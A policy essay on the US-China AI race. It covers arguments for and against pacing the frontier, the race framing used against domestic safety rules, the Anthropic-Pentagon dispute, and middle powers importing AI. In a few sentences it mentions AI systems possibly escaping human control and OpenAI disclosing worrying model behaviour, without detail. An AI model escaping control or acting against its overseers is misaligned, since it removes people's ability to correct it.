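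Anthropic's CEO wants the United States to stop selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, act against smuggling, remote access and distillation, and improve security at American labs. He expects these measures to widen the American lead significantly over three to five years, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Under this plan, American companies could slow down and still stay ahead, because the chip controls that hold China back would give them time to be careful.

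The plan is coherent, but its timescales don't match well. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the danger. In May his company put the American lead at several months or more. He also expects the chip measures to work over years, but thinks a swarm of agents could become dangerous within months. The companies may therefore need the extra time before the export controls have produced it.

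American companies may be able to slow down for longer than the size of their lead suggests. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to draw on. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and each month of American delay also delays China by half a month. American companies could then slow down by a year before China caught up.

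Whether an American slowdown also slows China depends on Chinese companies copying American work, which Amodei wants to prevent. If he succeeds, China falls further behind at first, but an American slowdown no longer slows it. Chip controls do not have this drawback.

Amodei has since kept both parts of his position. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, use speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. In early December he said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). In July, more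 than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had also called for the American government to prepare to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP.

People who want dominance in AI think Amodei concedes too much. The headline of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes this complaint. It would be fair if Amodei wanted to slow down regardless of what China did, but he has ruled that out.

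### The moving deadline and the missing scenarios

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied to the 2028 paper about two weeks after it appeared. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, he compares Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma and questions seven of the company's assumptions.

In January 2025, Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sixteen months later, Anthropic was writing about 2028. Ding has heard since 2017 that such AI is two years away. The date matters here, as it does in the dispute over chip sales, because the case for export controls weakens if AI takes a decade or more to change the balance of power.

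Anthropic can answer part of this. It wrote that it expected transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, which is consistent with Amodei's earlier dates. The acceleration that began in the summer of 2026, after Ding wrote, also makes short timelines harder to dismiss. One of Ding's readers objected that he had barely considered AI that improves itself.

Ding has a better argument about what happens after a model exists. Anthropic says a government could deploy new military capabilities in weeks. Ding's historical research suggests that armed forces take decades to absorb a technology this general. He grants that AI might be different, but mentions an OpenAI team of three engineers who built a product without writing any of the code and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up after the AI. An army would have far more to reorganise. Fast progress in the models does not settle this dispute,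 because the delay comes from the organisations that use them.

In ChinAI, Ding also rejects the choice between two scenarios, saying the world does not divide neatly into American and Chinese AI. Perplexity, an American company, lets subscribers use a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot and once offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove its censorship.

The two scenarios also cover too few possibilities. In the bad one, China is a few months behind in 2028, roughly where Anthropic thought it was in May 2026, so the paper compares a much larger American lead with one that has barely changed. It leaves out a lead of six to twelve months, a China that is close behind but more careful, and an American government that abuses its lead, although Amodei had ranked democracies second among the dangers four months earlier.

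Ding's last main objection is that technology does not determine a country's political system. Americans once expected the internet to bring democracy to China, Russia and Iran, and it did not. He thinks Anthropic makes the same mistake in reverse when it expects Chinese AI to spread authoritarian rule. He cites the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who doubt that Chinese-style infrastructure would make a government more repressive unless it had already embraced authoritarianism.

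This is a good reply to the fear that Brazil or Kenya would become a dictatorship by buying Chinese AI. But Anthropic also worries that AI could make existing authoritarian governments impossible to remove, and the internet's failure to liberate people is weak evidence about that risk. Ding thinks AI surveillance is a serious concern, but he denies that repression would become entrenched around the world if China were level with the United States in AI.

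On cybersecurity, Anthropic says that if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model like Mythos, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, the CCP would have had access to it before anyone else. Ding sees some validity in this argument too, because Chinese rules on reporting vulnerabilities might apply, though he finds them ambiguous.

### From a better model to military domination

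Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, responded to Amodei's September essay the day after it appeared. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot stop developing AI while China continues. But he thinks there are steps missing between China gaining a lead in AI and Amodei's fear that it would "militarily dominate democracies".

Different countries may lead in models, robotics, cyber defence and manufacturing. Besides AI, drones need minerals, factories, trained engineers and military units to operate them, and a higher benchmark score provides none of these. A lead in capability matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. Bauschard asks whether the advantage works outside a benchmark, can defeat countermeasures, and will last beyond the next model release.

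Amodei's supporters can supply the missing steps most easily for cyberattacks, which need no minerals and few factories. With access to Mythos, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker who had the same list of bugs a few months before anyone else could do a great deal of harm. That head start is the kind of specific gap Bauschard asks for, though it is still some way short of domination.

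It is harder to show that a lead in models would bring an advantage in drones. Amodei expects powerful AI to improve their design and speed up their manufacture, but a country with more factories might still build more of them. Anthropic accepts part of this point, warning that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. If so, a lead in models is neither necessary nor sufficient for military advantage.

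Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey the Chinese government. But Amodei covers both possibilities. He says that Chinese projects will risk losing control of their systems, and that if they keep control, they will be able to dominate other countries.

The weaker part of Amodei's argument is the contrast with American companies, which he says "are carefully preventing" the risks. Shultz replies that OpenAI had just disclosed six more examples of worrying behaviour by its models. Amodei's essay also mentions incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. If American companies cannot yet control their systems reliably, reaching the most powerful AI first may only mean losing control of it first. Amodei would presumably agree, since this risk is why he wants to slow down.

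Bauschard's most serious warning is about how China might react to losing, and it draws on a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. The report said that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it succeeded. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American lead to deter aggression, and it might once it exists, but China would have a reason to act in the years before then. Amodei's doubts about nuclear deterrence add to this concern. If powerful AI could find a country's nuclear submarines, Chinese leaders have as much reason as Americans to fear the other side's lead.

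### Whether a lead helps in talks with China

Anthropic says the prospects for safety talks with China are best when the United States has a large advantage, because the leading country has more influence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly doubted that China would discuss safety if it were ahead. Ding thinks tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if governments come to rely on mechanisms built into chips to verify an agreement. He accepts that the controls may be justified despite this harm, but wants Anthropic to acknowledge it. He also doubts that a large American lead necessarily makes AI safer, and results from formal models of AI races are mixed on this question.

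Chinese reactions to the September essay were hostile. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as Stan reported. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times, a state newspaper, that Amodei wanted China's cooperation on pacing AI while trying to hold it back. Yet within two weeks the Chinese government had agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel with the United States, which still had its export controls in place. So the two countries were able to agree to talks despite the controls and without waiting for a 12- to 24-month lead. Neither has accepted a limit on its own AI development, so there is no evidence yet on whether a lead would help secure one.

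The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as great as Amodei says, a coalition of democracies cannot govern them alone, and it proposes a United Nations process to develop verification. Amodei also wants a global agreement eventually, but he wants democracies to be ahead when they negotiate it. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must be prepared to threaten what he calls throttling, and to give it up in exchange for a pacing deal that binds both sides. A verified freeze with the United States a year ahead would meet Amodei's condition for a pause, but by Salib's reasoning China would refuse it.

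## The case that the race framing harms citizens

Amodei would let American companies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and most advocates of dominance do not want them to slow down at all. On both views, how much protection people get from AI depends on how far ahead their country is. Critics of the race framing argue that this harms citizens, who lose safeguards they would otherwise have had, often without debate over whether the safeguards were any good, while the companies that keep talking about the race benefit.

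Some critics consider the race a pretext. *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (Common Dreams, 2026) argues that the government and large technology companies use fear of China to persuade a sceptical public to accept the AI build-out. Others grant that countries compete. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) accepts that AI creates real national security problems, but asks whether a country that drops its safety rules becomes any safer.

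### How a domestic rule becomes help for China

Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill that would make AI developers test their largest models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Legislators would normally ask what the tests might catch, what they cost, and who would suffer if nobody ran them. But once an opponent says the bill would help China win the AI race, they have to decide whether it would slow American companies down, and almost any rule does, at least slightly. If losing the race would be a catastrophe, even a slight delay is too much, so the bill can fail without anyone having shown that the tests were useless.

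Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that the national security gained from each extra month of speed outweighs any danger that oversight could prevent, so the country should win first and write the rules later. People can use this reasoning equally well against any rule, from a pointless form to a test that would prevent an epidemic, because it doesn't require them to compare the delay a rule causes with what the rule achieves.

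In Ireland in September, for example, Trump answered calls for a slowdown by pointing to the American lead. He accepted that some rules were necessary but named none, and he attributed the warnings about AI to "negative forces", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). His one argument on the merits was that winning would help the country deal with AI's dangers.

The appeal to China is also hard to answer because opponents of regulation can make it whether or not China regulates AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, reports that industry witnesses connected lightly regulated AI with American values and that several senators then took up the idea. One speaker cautioned "against adopting regulations that China has put in place". In January 2025 David Sacks assumed the opposite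 about China when he defended Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI. He complained that the order had held American companies back without asking whether China would do the same, and added "(Obviously not.)"

China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. Abiri notes that Chinese regulators held back ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, for about six months while they completed a security assessment. The rules partly enforce loyalty to "core socialist values", which does nothing to protect Chinese users, but they still slow developers down.

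The race framing helps rules that hold China back. Officials used it to justify export controls, which are among the strictest rules the American government has placed on the chip industry. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But rules that protect Americans from American companies have to overcome an extra objection.

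### The argument in use since 2018

*When the Chips Are Down*, published in April 2026 by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how technology companies used the idea of a race with China to promote policies ranging from export controls and military partnerships to lighter regulation. One of the co-authors wrote Transformer's article, which draws on the paper and cites testimony, advertisements, company submissions and press reports. A history like this can show that companies kept using the argument and what they wanted when they used it, but not how any particular vote would have gone otherwise.

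Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used the argument in April 2018. Senators had called him to testify after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, an incident that had nothing to do with China. He told them that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". His notes for the hearing show that he was also prepared to argue that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese firms, if anyone proposed it.

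In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have been the first American law to require companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged them to contact their representatives. The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main stated objection was that it applied only to the largest models, regardless of how they were used, so the argument about China may have had little effect on the outcome.

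OpenAI invoked China much more heavily in its March 2025 comments on the planned AI Action Plan, mentioning it more than 30 times and using it to support every proposal, Transformer reports. Some of the proposals, such as building data centres faster, were clearly relevant to national strength. But OpenAI also wanted looser copyright restrictions on training data, an issue mainly between AI companies and the people whose work they use.

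OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with federal agencies. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Abiri adds that Anthropic urged officials to find and remove regulatory barriers to rapid deployment, so requests for less regulation were not limited to companies that dislike talk of safety.

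In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. Supporters of the ban warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. Opponents of SB 1047 had argued against a particular bill, but the ban would have ruled out laws that nobody had written yet. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1, which shows that politicians can resist an appeal to competition with China.

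The industry has since put more money behind the argument. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements in 2025 about protecting America's competitive edge, and its head warned that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, that raised over $100 million. It supports candidates who favour AI, and it opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

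### What the companies' motives prove

Many people who argue that America must win an AI race have money at stake. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Trump's second inauguration to tell the president that America had to win "the AI War". His company had won a $249 million contract from the Defense Department in 2022. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One of them later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

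But people who profit from a claim can still be right about it. China would be a serious competitor even if no company had lobbied on the issue. The critics have backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, which also funded two of the think tanks that seem to have shaped Biden's approach to AI.

A more useful question is whether people apply the argument to policies they favor. Scott Alexander points out in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, also wanted to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Someone who thought that even the smallest loss of ground to China was intolerable would oppose those sales first. Sacks can reply that he defines winning as worldwide use of American technology.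 By that definition, a safety test at an AI company sets America back only if it makes customers choose a Chinese product, and they might prefer a tested American one.

Government officials often believe in the race without any financial reason to. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces Axios reporters' account of their private conversations with Biden's senior officials. The officials worried about ethics, misinformation and job losses, but they said they had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead. Such belief explains better than lobbying why the framing survived a change of government, but citizens' protections came second either way.

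Edelman said in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* that the United States does very well, economically and politically, when it has a competitor, as it did during the Cold War. He nevertheless thinks Americans rely too much on the idea of a competitor because it is simple. Critics of the race framing can accept that a competitor can help, since a country can use competition to justify spending on research without using it to reject a privacy law.

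### What safety rules would cost the American lead

Unlike most of these critics, Alexander accepts the race for the sake of argument and tries to calculate how far safety rules would set the United States back. He considers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These would mostly require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help someone hack infrastructure or make biological weapons, and tell the government about any that could.

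He starts with the budgets of two non-profits that already run such tests, estimating METR's at $5 million a year and Apollo Research's at $15 million. If a large company had to spend $25 million on similar work, and its next model cost at least $25 billion to train, the tests would add about 0.1% to the cost. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of about 1%. He allows another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits. With the combined 2% increase, American companies that could have trained a model with 10 times as much compute as China's best could train one with about 9.8 times as much.

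The loss is even easier to judge when converted into time. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, a 2% loss sets the United States back three to six days.

Chip sales have a much larger effect. Alexander cites projections by the think tank IFP that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Selling advanced chips directly to China could cut the ratio to about two.

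Alexander's figures are rough, and he wrote in 2025, when the bills he examined were modest. The figures are least reliable where they convert delay into money, because a company can buy more chips but cannot recover a month spent waiting for a regulator. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports a similar delay in 2026, when an export restriction forced Anthropic to halt its activities for two weeks before it got limited permission to release its Mythos 5 model. The US government imposed the restriction even though it worries about losing to China. Two weeks is longer than the total loss of time in Alexander's estimate. If the American lead is only several months, as Anthropic thought in May, a few delays of that length would use up a noticeable part of it.

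The estimate's second gap, which matters more for ordinary people, is that it covers only rules for the companies that train frontier models. Alexander defends those rules, but he grants that rules for everyone who uses AI could cost far more. His example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess every year whether it discriminates, and lets people appeal against its decisions. He fears such rules would discourage small organisations from using AI at all, and he expects China to compete best in widespread use. But someone rejected for a job by an AI system needs this kind of protection, and a cheap test for biological weapons doesn't help them. His estimate therefore shows that the race is a poor reason to reject frontier safety rules, but it doesn't settle how much countries should give up for fair treatment in hiring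 or health care.

Abiri goes further than Alexander, claiming that well-designed rules often speed up innovation. Britain's financial regulator cut the average time to authorisation by 40% with a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try new products under supervision. American drug regulators reduced their median review time from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These are good reasons to give regulators clear procedures and enough staff. However, in both cases better regulation replaced worse, whereas an AI developer who opposes a new rule is comparing it with no rule. Abiri acknowledges that bad rules do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed to limit risk-taking on Wall Street, raised American banks' costs by over $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

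Opponents of AI regulation usually cite Europe as a warning. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to innovate and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose work Abiri draws on, agrees that European rules impose real costs, especially on small firms. But she attributes most of Europe's lag in technology to other causes, including shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration policy.

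Some safety rules might even help the United States stay ahead, so advocates of dominance have little reason to oppose them. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, which is useful against both Chinese spies and rogue AI. Alexander also mentions location tags on chips, which would help governments verify a future pause and could be used against smugglers right away.

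### Whether deregulation makes a country safer

Even a costly rule is worth having if the country would be in more danger without it. Abiri argues that deregulation fails as a security policy, and he breaks the case for it into three premises that must all be true:

- A country that deregulates gains a lead that rivals cannot quickly erase.
- Safety rules slow companies down enough to affect the race.
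- Being first adds more security than rapid, lightly regulated deployment takes away.

He rejects all three premises and expects rivals to catch up within months. The third is the most important because it can fail even if the lead lasts.

Abiri begins with deception. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly sent share prices down. He wants rules that make images easier to trace, force social media companies to disclose how they choose what to promote, and make them liable for foreseeable harm. Without such rules, he argues, a foreign intelligence agency can spread falsehoods at very little cost. AI companies had promised to label synthetic content voluntarily, but he describes their progress as sporadic at best.

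For the few years after that, he worries more about biological weapons. AI could explain steps that once required a trained specialist, so he wants suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and AI developers to check what their models can do. In the longer term, he fears that competing governments will deploy AI that nobody can control.

American law does not bind a Russian spy or a Chinese developer, which is a bigger problem for some of these rules than for others. A social media company can label or remove a fake video whichever country's model produced it, and a DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order without knowing whether AI helped write it. Rules for the models themselves do less good if people can download a foreign model that is just as capable and has weaker safeguards.

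Rules for American companies cover more of the danger from AI when the American lead is larger. If American models are well ahead, then for some months they are the only ones that can help with the most dangerous tasks, and the rules cover nearly all of the danger. If Chinese models are equally capable, the same rules cover perhaps half of it. So someone who is more confident that the United States leads has more reason to support regulating its developers.

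Leading in AI has security benefits that Abiri says little about, such as finding software flaws before an attacker does. But Americans get that benefit only if developers give banks and software makers time to fix the flaws before widely releasing the model that found them. A company rushing to beat its competitors might skip this step.

The title *Mutually Assured Deregulation* refers to what happens when rivals all reason this way. In 2023 China weakened its draft rules on generative AI, dropping a plan to license every service in advance, and reports at the time attributed this to the government's wish to support the industry. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China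 arguing for safety guardrails. American talk about a race can therefore lead to Chinese citizens losing protections. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race even if it is not racing now.

### Power over a country's own citizens

A government that can use AI against foreign enemies can also use it at home. The race framing makes this easier to overlook, because people who talk about American or Chinese dominance tend to treat everyone in a country as having the same interests. In 2018, for example, Zuckerberg warned senators about falling behind in facial recognition, which Chinese security agencies were using to watch people in Xinjiang. Americans had good reason to ask whether they wanted their own police to have the world's best facial recognition.

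Amodei recognised this danger when he wrote that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like autocracies. His company, Anthropic, then sought assurances from the American government that nobody would use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier from defence work.

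Two courts reached different conclusions about the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

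The government has a reasonable argument that the president and Congress should decide, rather than Anthropic, because voters elect them. An army that depends on a supplier's permission might also lose that permission during a war. And the Pentagon's refusal to promise not to use Claude to spy on Americans is not evidence that it was doing so.

Even so, the case is a warning for people who expect a democratic lead in AI to protect freedom automatically. Anthropic agrees with the government that the United States must stay ahead of China, and it asked for two limits that many Americans would expect their government to observe anyway. The company now has a security designation, which the government has so far defended successfully on appeal.

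Defenders of a democratic lead can fairly reply that a Chinese company could not have sued its government over such a dispute and won even part of the case. The Senate's vote on the moratorium is further evidence that American institutions still constrain both companies and officials. But courts usually act after the fact, and citizens may never learn that the government has watched them. Nor can voters punish a programme they do not know about.

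The two rulings also concerned how the government may treat a supplier, a narrower question than how it may use AI on the public. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would affect only the models it sells, and the Pentagon could buy from a company with fewer objections. A law against mass surveillance, of the kind Amodei has proposed, would apply whichever company supplied the AI. But Congress would have to pass it, and opponents there could argue that China has no such law.

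## The case for buying AI from abroad

Most countries could never win an AI race. Supporters of buying from abroad think these countries can still do well by importing AI and using it, as they already do with aircraft and medicines. Most of this advice is for middle powers, which are countries such as Japan and Brazil that have substantial economies but cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI. But one of the boldest versions of the argument came from an American who thought the United States did not need to lead either.

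### Why sellers want customers everywhere

In early 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Matt Pottinger of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies wrote that the United States had to lead the world in AI to preserve its national security. John Tamny replied in RealClearMarkets' *It Matters Not One Bit Which Country 'Wins' Artificial Intelligence* that this was no more rational than saying the country must lead in growing bananas. He argued that buyers can use a product just as well when it comes from overseas. Apple sells about a fifth of its iPhones in China, and Americans rushed to download DeepSeek's app even though it was Chinese. Google and Amazon were planning to spend $75 billion and $100 billion that year, much of it on AI, and Tamny thought their shareholders would never allow it if the companies meant to keep the results in the United States.

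Tamny is right about what sellers want, but a government can stop a sale that both sides want. He expected Nvidia's chips to reach China whatever the rules said. Some do, but Chinese companies are still short of them. AI companies also restrict access themselves. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 widely but redirects many questions about cybersecurity and biology to weaker models, and security teams must apply to use the full cyber abilities of its Mythos 5.2 model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

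Scott Alexander makes a more careful case from history in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but the balance of power between countries didn't change, and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford were early with cars, but Toyota became just as important. Alexander allows two main exceptions. One is nuclear weapons, because a country either has them or doesn't. The other is AI that improves itself so fast that a rival with a six-month lead could have vastly better technology overnight. Otherwise he expects AI to be more like the stealth bomber, which made America's planes slightly better than its enemies'.

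He adds that people often dismiss the dangers of AI because it is just another technology, then say that slowing down would be unacceptable because the country has to win. These positions conflict, because losing the race hardly matters if AI is ordinary, and the dangers matter a great deal if it is extraordinary.

Alexander wrote this before GPT-5 existed and was sceptical that AI could improve itself quickly while computing power was scarce. Now that AI helps build its successors, his second exception deserves more weight than he gave it. But it gives a country reason to race only if that country could win, so Brazil, for example, would gain nothing by entering the race and coming fifth.

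Every developed country now has electricity, but the places that got it decades late were poorer in the meantime. A country can safely let others invent a technology, but it will be worse off if it is slow to use it.

### A worked example of comparative advantage

Even a country that is worse at making everything can gain from trade. Suppose country A needs 10 units of resources (workers, energy and so on) to produce a unit of AI, and 20 to produce a machine tool. Country B needs 60 for the AI and 30 for the machine tool.

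Whether two countries gain from trade depends on how much of one product each gives up to make the other. Country A gives up half a machine tool for each unit of AI it makes, while country B gives up two. Both therefore gain if A trades each unit of AI to B for more than half a machine tool but less than two.

If the AI is priced at one machine tool, country B spends 30 units making the machine and trades it for AI that would have cost 60 units to produce at home. Country A spends 10 units on the AI and gets a machine that would have cost it 20. If the price were 1.9 machine tools, country B would spend 57 units and save only 3. It should still import, but nearly all the gain would go to country A. A buyer does much better when several sellers compete on price.

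The example assumes that each country's costs stay the same and that country A keeps selling. Engineers in country B might get better at building AI with practice, which is the usual argument for protecting a young industry. But they would have to improve faster than the leaders, who have far more chips to practise on.

Country B could also keep a small AI industry in case it lost access to imports. If it made a tenth of its AI at home for 60 units each and imported the rest for 30, its average cost would be 33, which is 10% more than importing everything. Frontier AI is harder to produce on a small scale, because a developer has to pay for a whole training run before it has anything to sell. A country that spends a tenth as much gets a weaker model, so its backup would be worse than the imports it lost.

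### Cheap to copy, expensive to run

Once a developer has trained a model, another copy costs almost nothing. The 31 July 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Flash is a 167-gigabyte download (Willison, 2026, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*), so it fits on a portable drive. The licence for its successor, V4.1 Flash, allows unrestricted commercial use, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)*. A foreign government that downloads the parameters can keep using them even if DeepSeek closes or China bans further releases.

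Running the model, however, takes chips and electricity for every answer. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), estimates that about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else. Only 32 countries have data centres built for AI. A government in any other country could download a Chinese model but would still need a foreign company's computers to run it for millions of people.

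A downloaded model also becomes outdated. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI strategy for middle powers, says in *Import Imperatives* that open models are usually a generation behind the frontier, and that Chinese companies may not keep releasing good ones once other countries depend on them. The old copy would keep working, but attackers and business rivals might have something better.

### What American and Chinese models cost

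AI companies usually charge by the token, a small piece of text such as a word or punctuation mark, and set separate prices for what the user sends and what the model writes. The table shows prices per million tokens. The Claude price comes from Anthropic, the GPT-6 prices from a comparison that Amplifying checked on 2 October, and the DeepSeek prices from Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026).

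| Model | Developer | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI (US) | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak hours | DeepSeek (China) | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, other hours | DeepSeek (China) | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI (US) | $0.10 | $0.50 |

American models are no longer always more expensive than Chinese ones. OpenAI's cheapest model in this comparison costs less than DeepSeek's. China's Moonshot has priced Kimi K3.1 Pro level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, according to Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026). Claude's output still costs about 67 times as much as DeepSeek's off-peak output, but Claude is also much more capable.

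Prices per token can mislead because some models use many more tokens than others to do the same job, so Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, also measures the cost per task. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, scored 46 on the company's intelligence index at $3.68 a task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*. Meta's Muse Wonder scored slightly lower, 44, and cost almost twice as much, at $6.95. But Meta also sells Muse Ember, which scored 36 at $0.14 a task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta*.

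A cheap model can be a bad buy if it fails too often. *Anthropic is winning on value, not price* (2026), by the investment research company PitchBook, puts the cost of a failure at $17. Suppose one model costs $1.20 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while another costs $0.26 and succeeds 65% of the time. The token cost per completed task is $1.33 for the first model and $0.40 for the second. If every failed attempt costs another $17, the cheaper model's total rises to about $9.55 and the more expensive model's to $3.22.

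Competition between the two countries has helped buyers, including those who never use a Chinese model. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI announced that it would cut the price of one model by 80% and another by 20%, and Anthropic abandoned a planned increase. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, attributes this to Chinese competition. In the terms of the worked example, a second seller moved the price towards country B's end of the range.

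Prices can also go up. In August DeepSeek was charging $0.28 per million output tokens for V4 Flash, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek's V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run*. By early September the company's own price list, *Models & Pricing*, showed $0.66 for the same model and $1.32 at peak hours. Anyone can host an open-weight model like this one, so customers facing a price rise can switch to another host, an option that customers of a closed model don't have. In August the hosting company Doubleword was offering V4 Flash for $0.18.

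### Import deals with a fallback at home

Leicht wants middle powers to import frontier AI under long-term agreements that their governments negotiate with the developers. He helped write a report on how the United States should export AI to its allies, and his advice to buyers favours American suppliers over Chinese ones.

He sees little point in a middle power trying to build its own frontier model. The country would need capital, energy, chips and talent, plus enough revenue to pay for the next model. Meanwhile, the leaders keep advancing, and the most ambitious projects elsewhere are meant to match the capacity the United States had a year ago. Like Anthropic, he doubts that new methods can make up for a shortage of chips.

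Companies such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada can follow some way behind the frontier, but Leicht worries that governments will mistake them for a way to reach it. A minister who has put a few hundred million into a national model can say for years that the problem is being dealt with. Governments may then push their own offices and businesses to use the local product. He jokes that French civil servants begin meetings by struggling for five minutes with a homegrown version of Zoom, then give up and use the phone.

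But he also thinks ordinary purchases are too fragile. A business that pays for access online has little control over the terms, and AI companies change their products often. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek told customers on 10 September that it would send requests for its V4 Pro model to V4.1 Flash from 14 September. It later backed down. The replacement was cheaper and, DeepSeek said, better, but a hospital that had tested its software with the old model would have had four days to test it again.

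Leicht's proposed agreements guard against three dangers, and he matches the protection to the danger:

- The supplier raises prices or offers a worse service. Buyers should design their software so that they can switch models.
- The supplier runs short of computing power and serves its own country or its own training runs first. Buyers should spread their contracts across data centres in several countries and perhaps build some at home.
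- The supplier cuts off access altogether, as happened for a time with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Buyers should run their most sensitive systems in secure domestic data centres and keep a weaker model available from a close ally.

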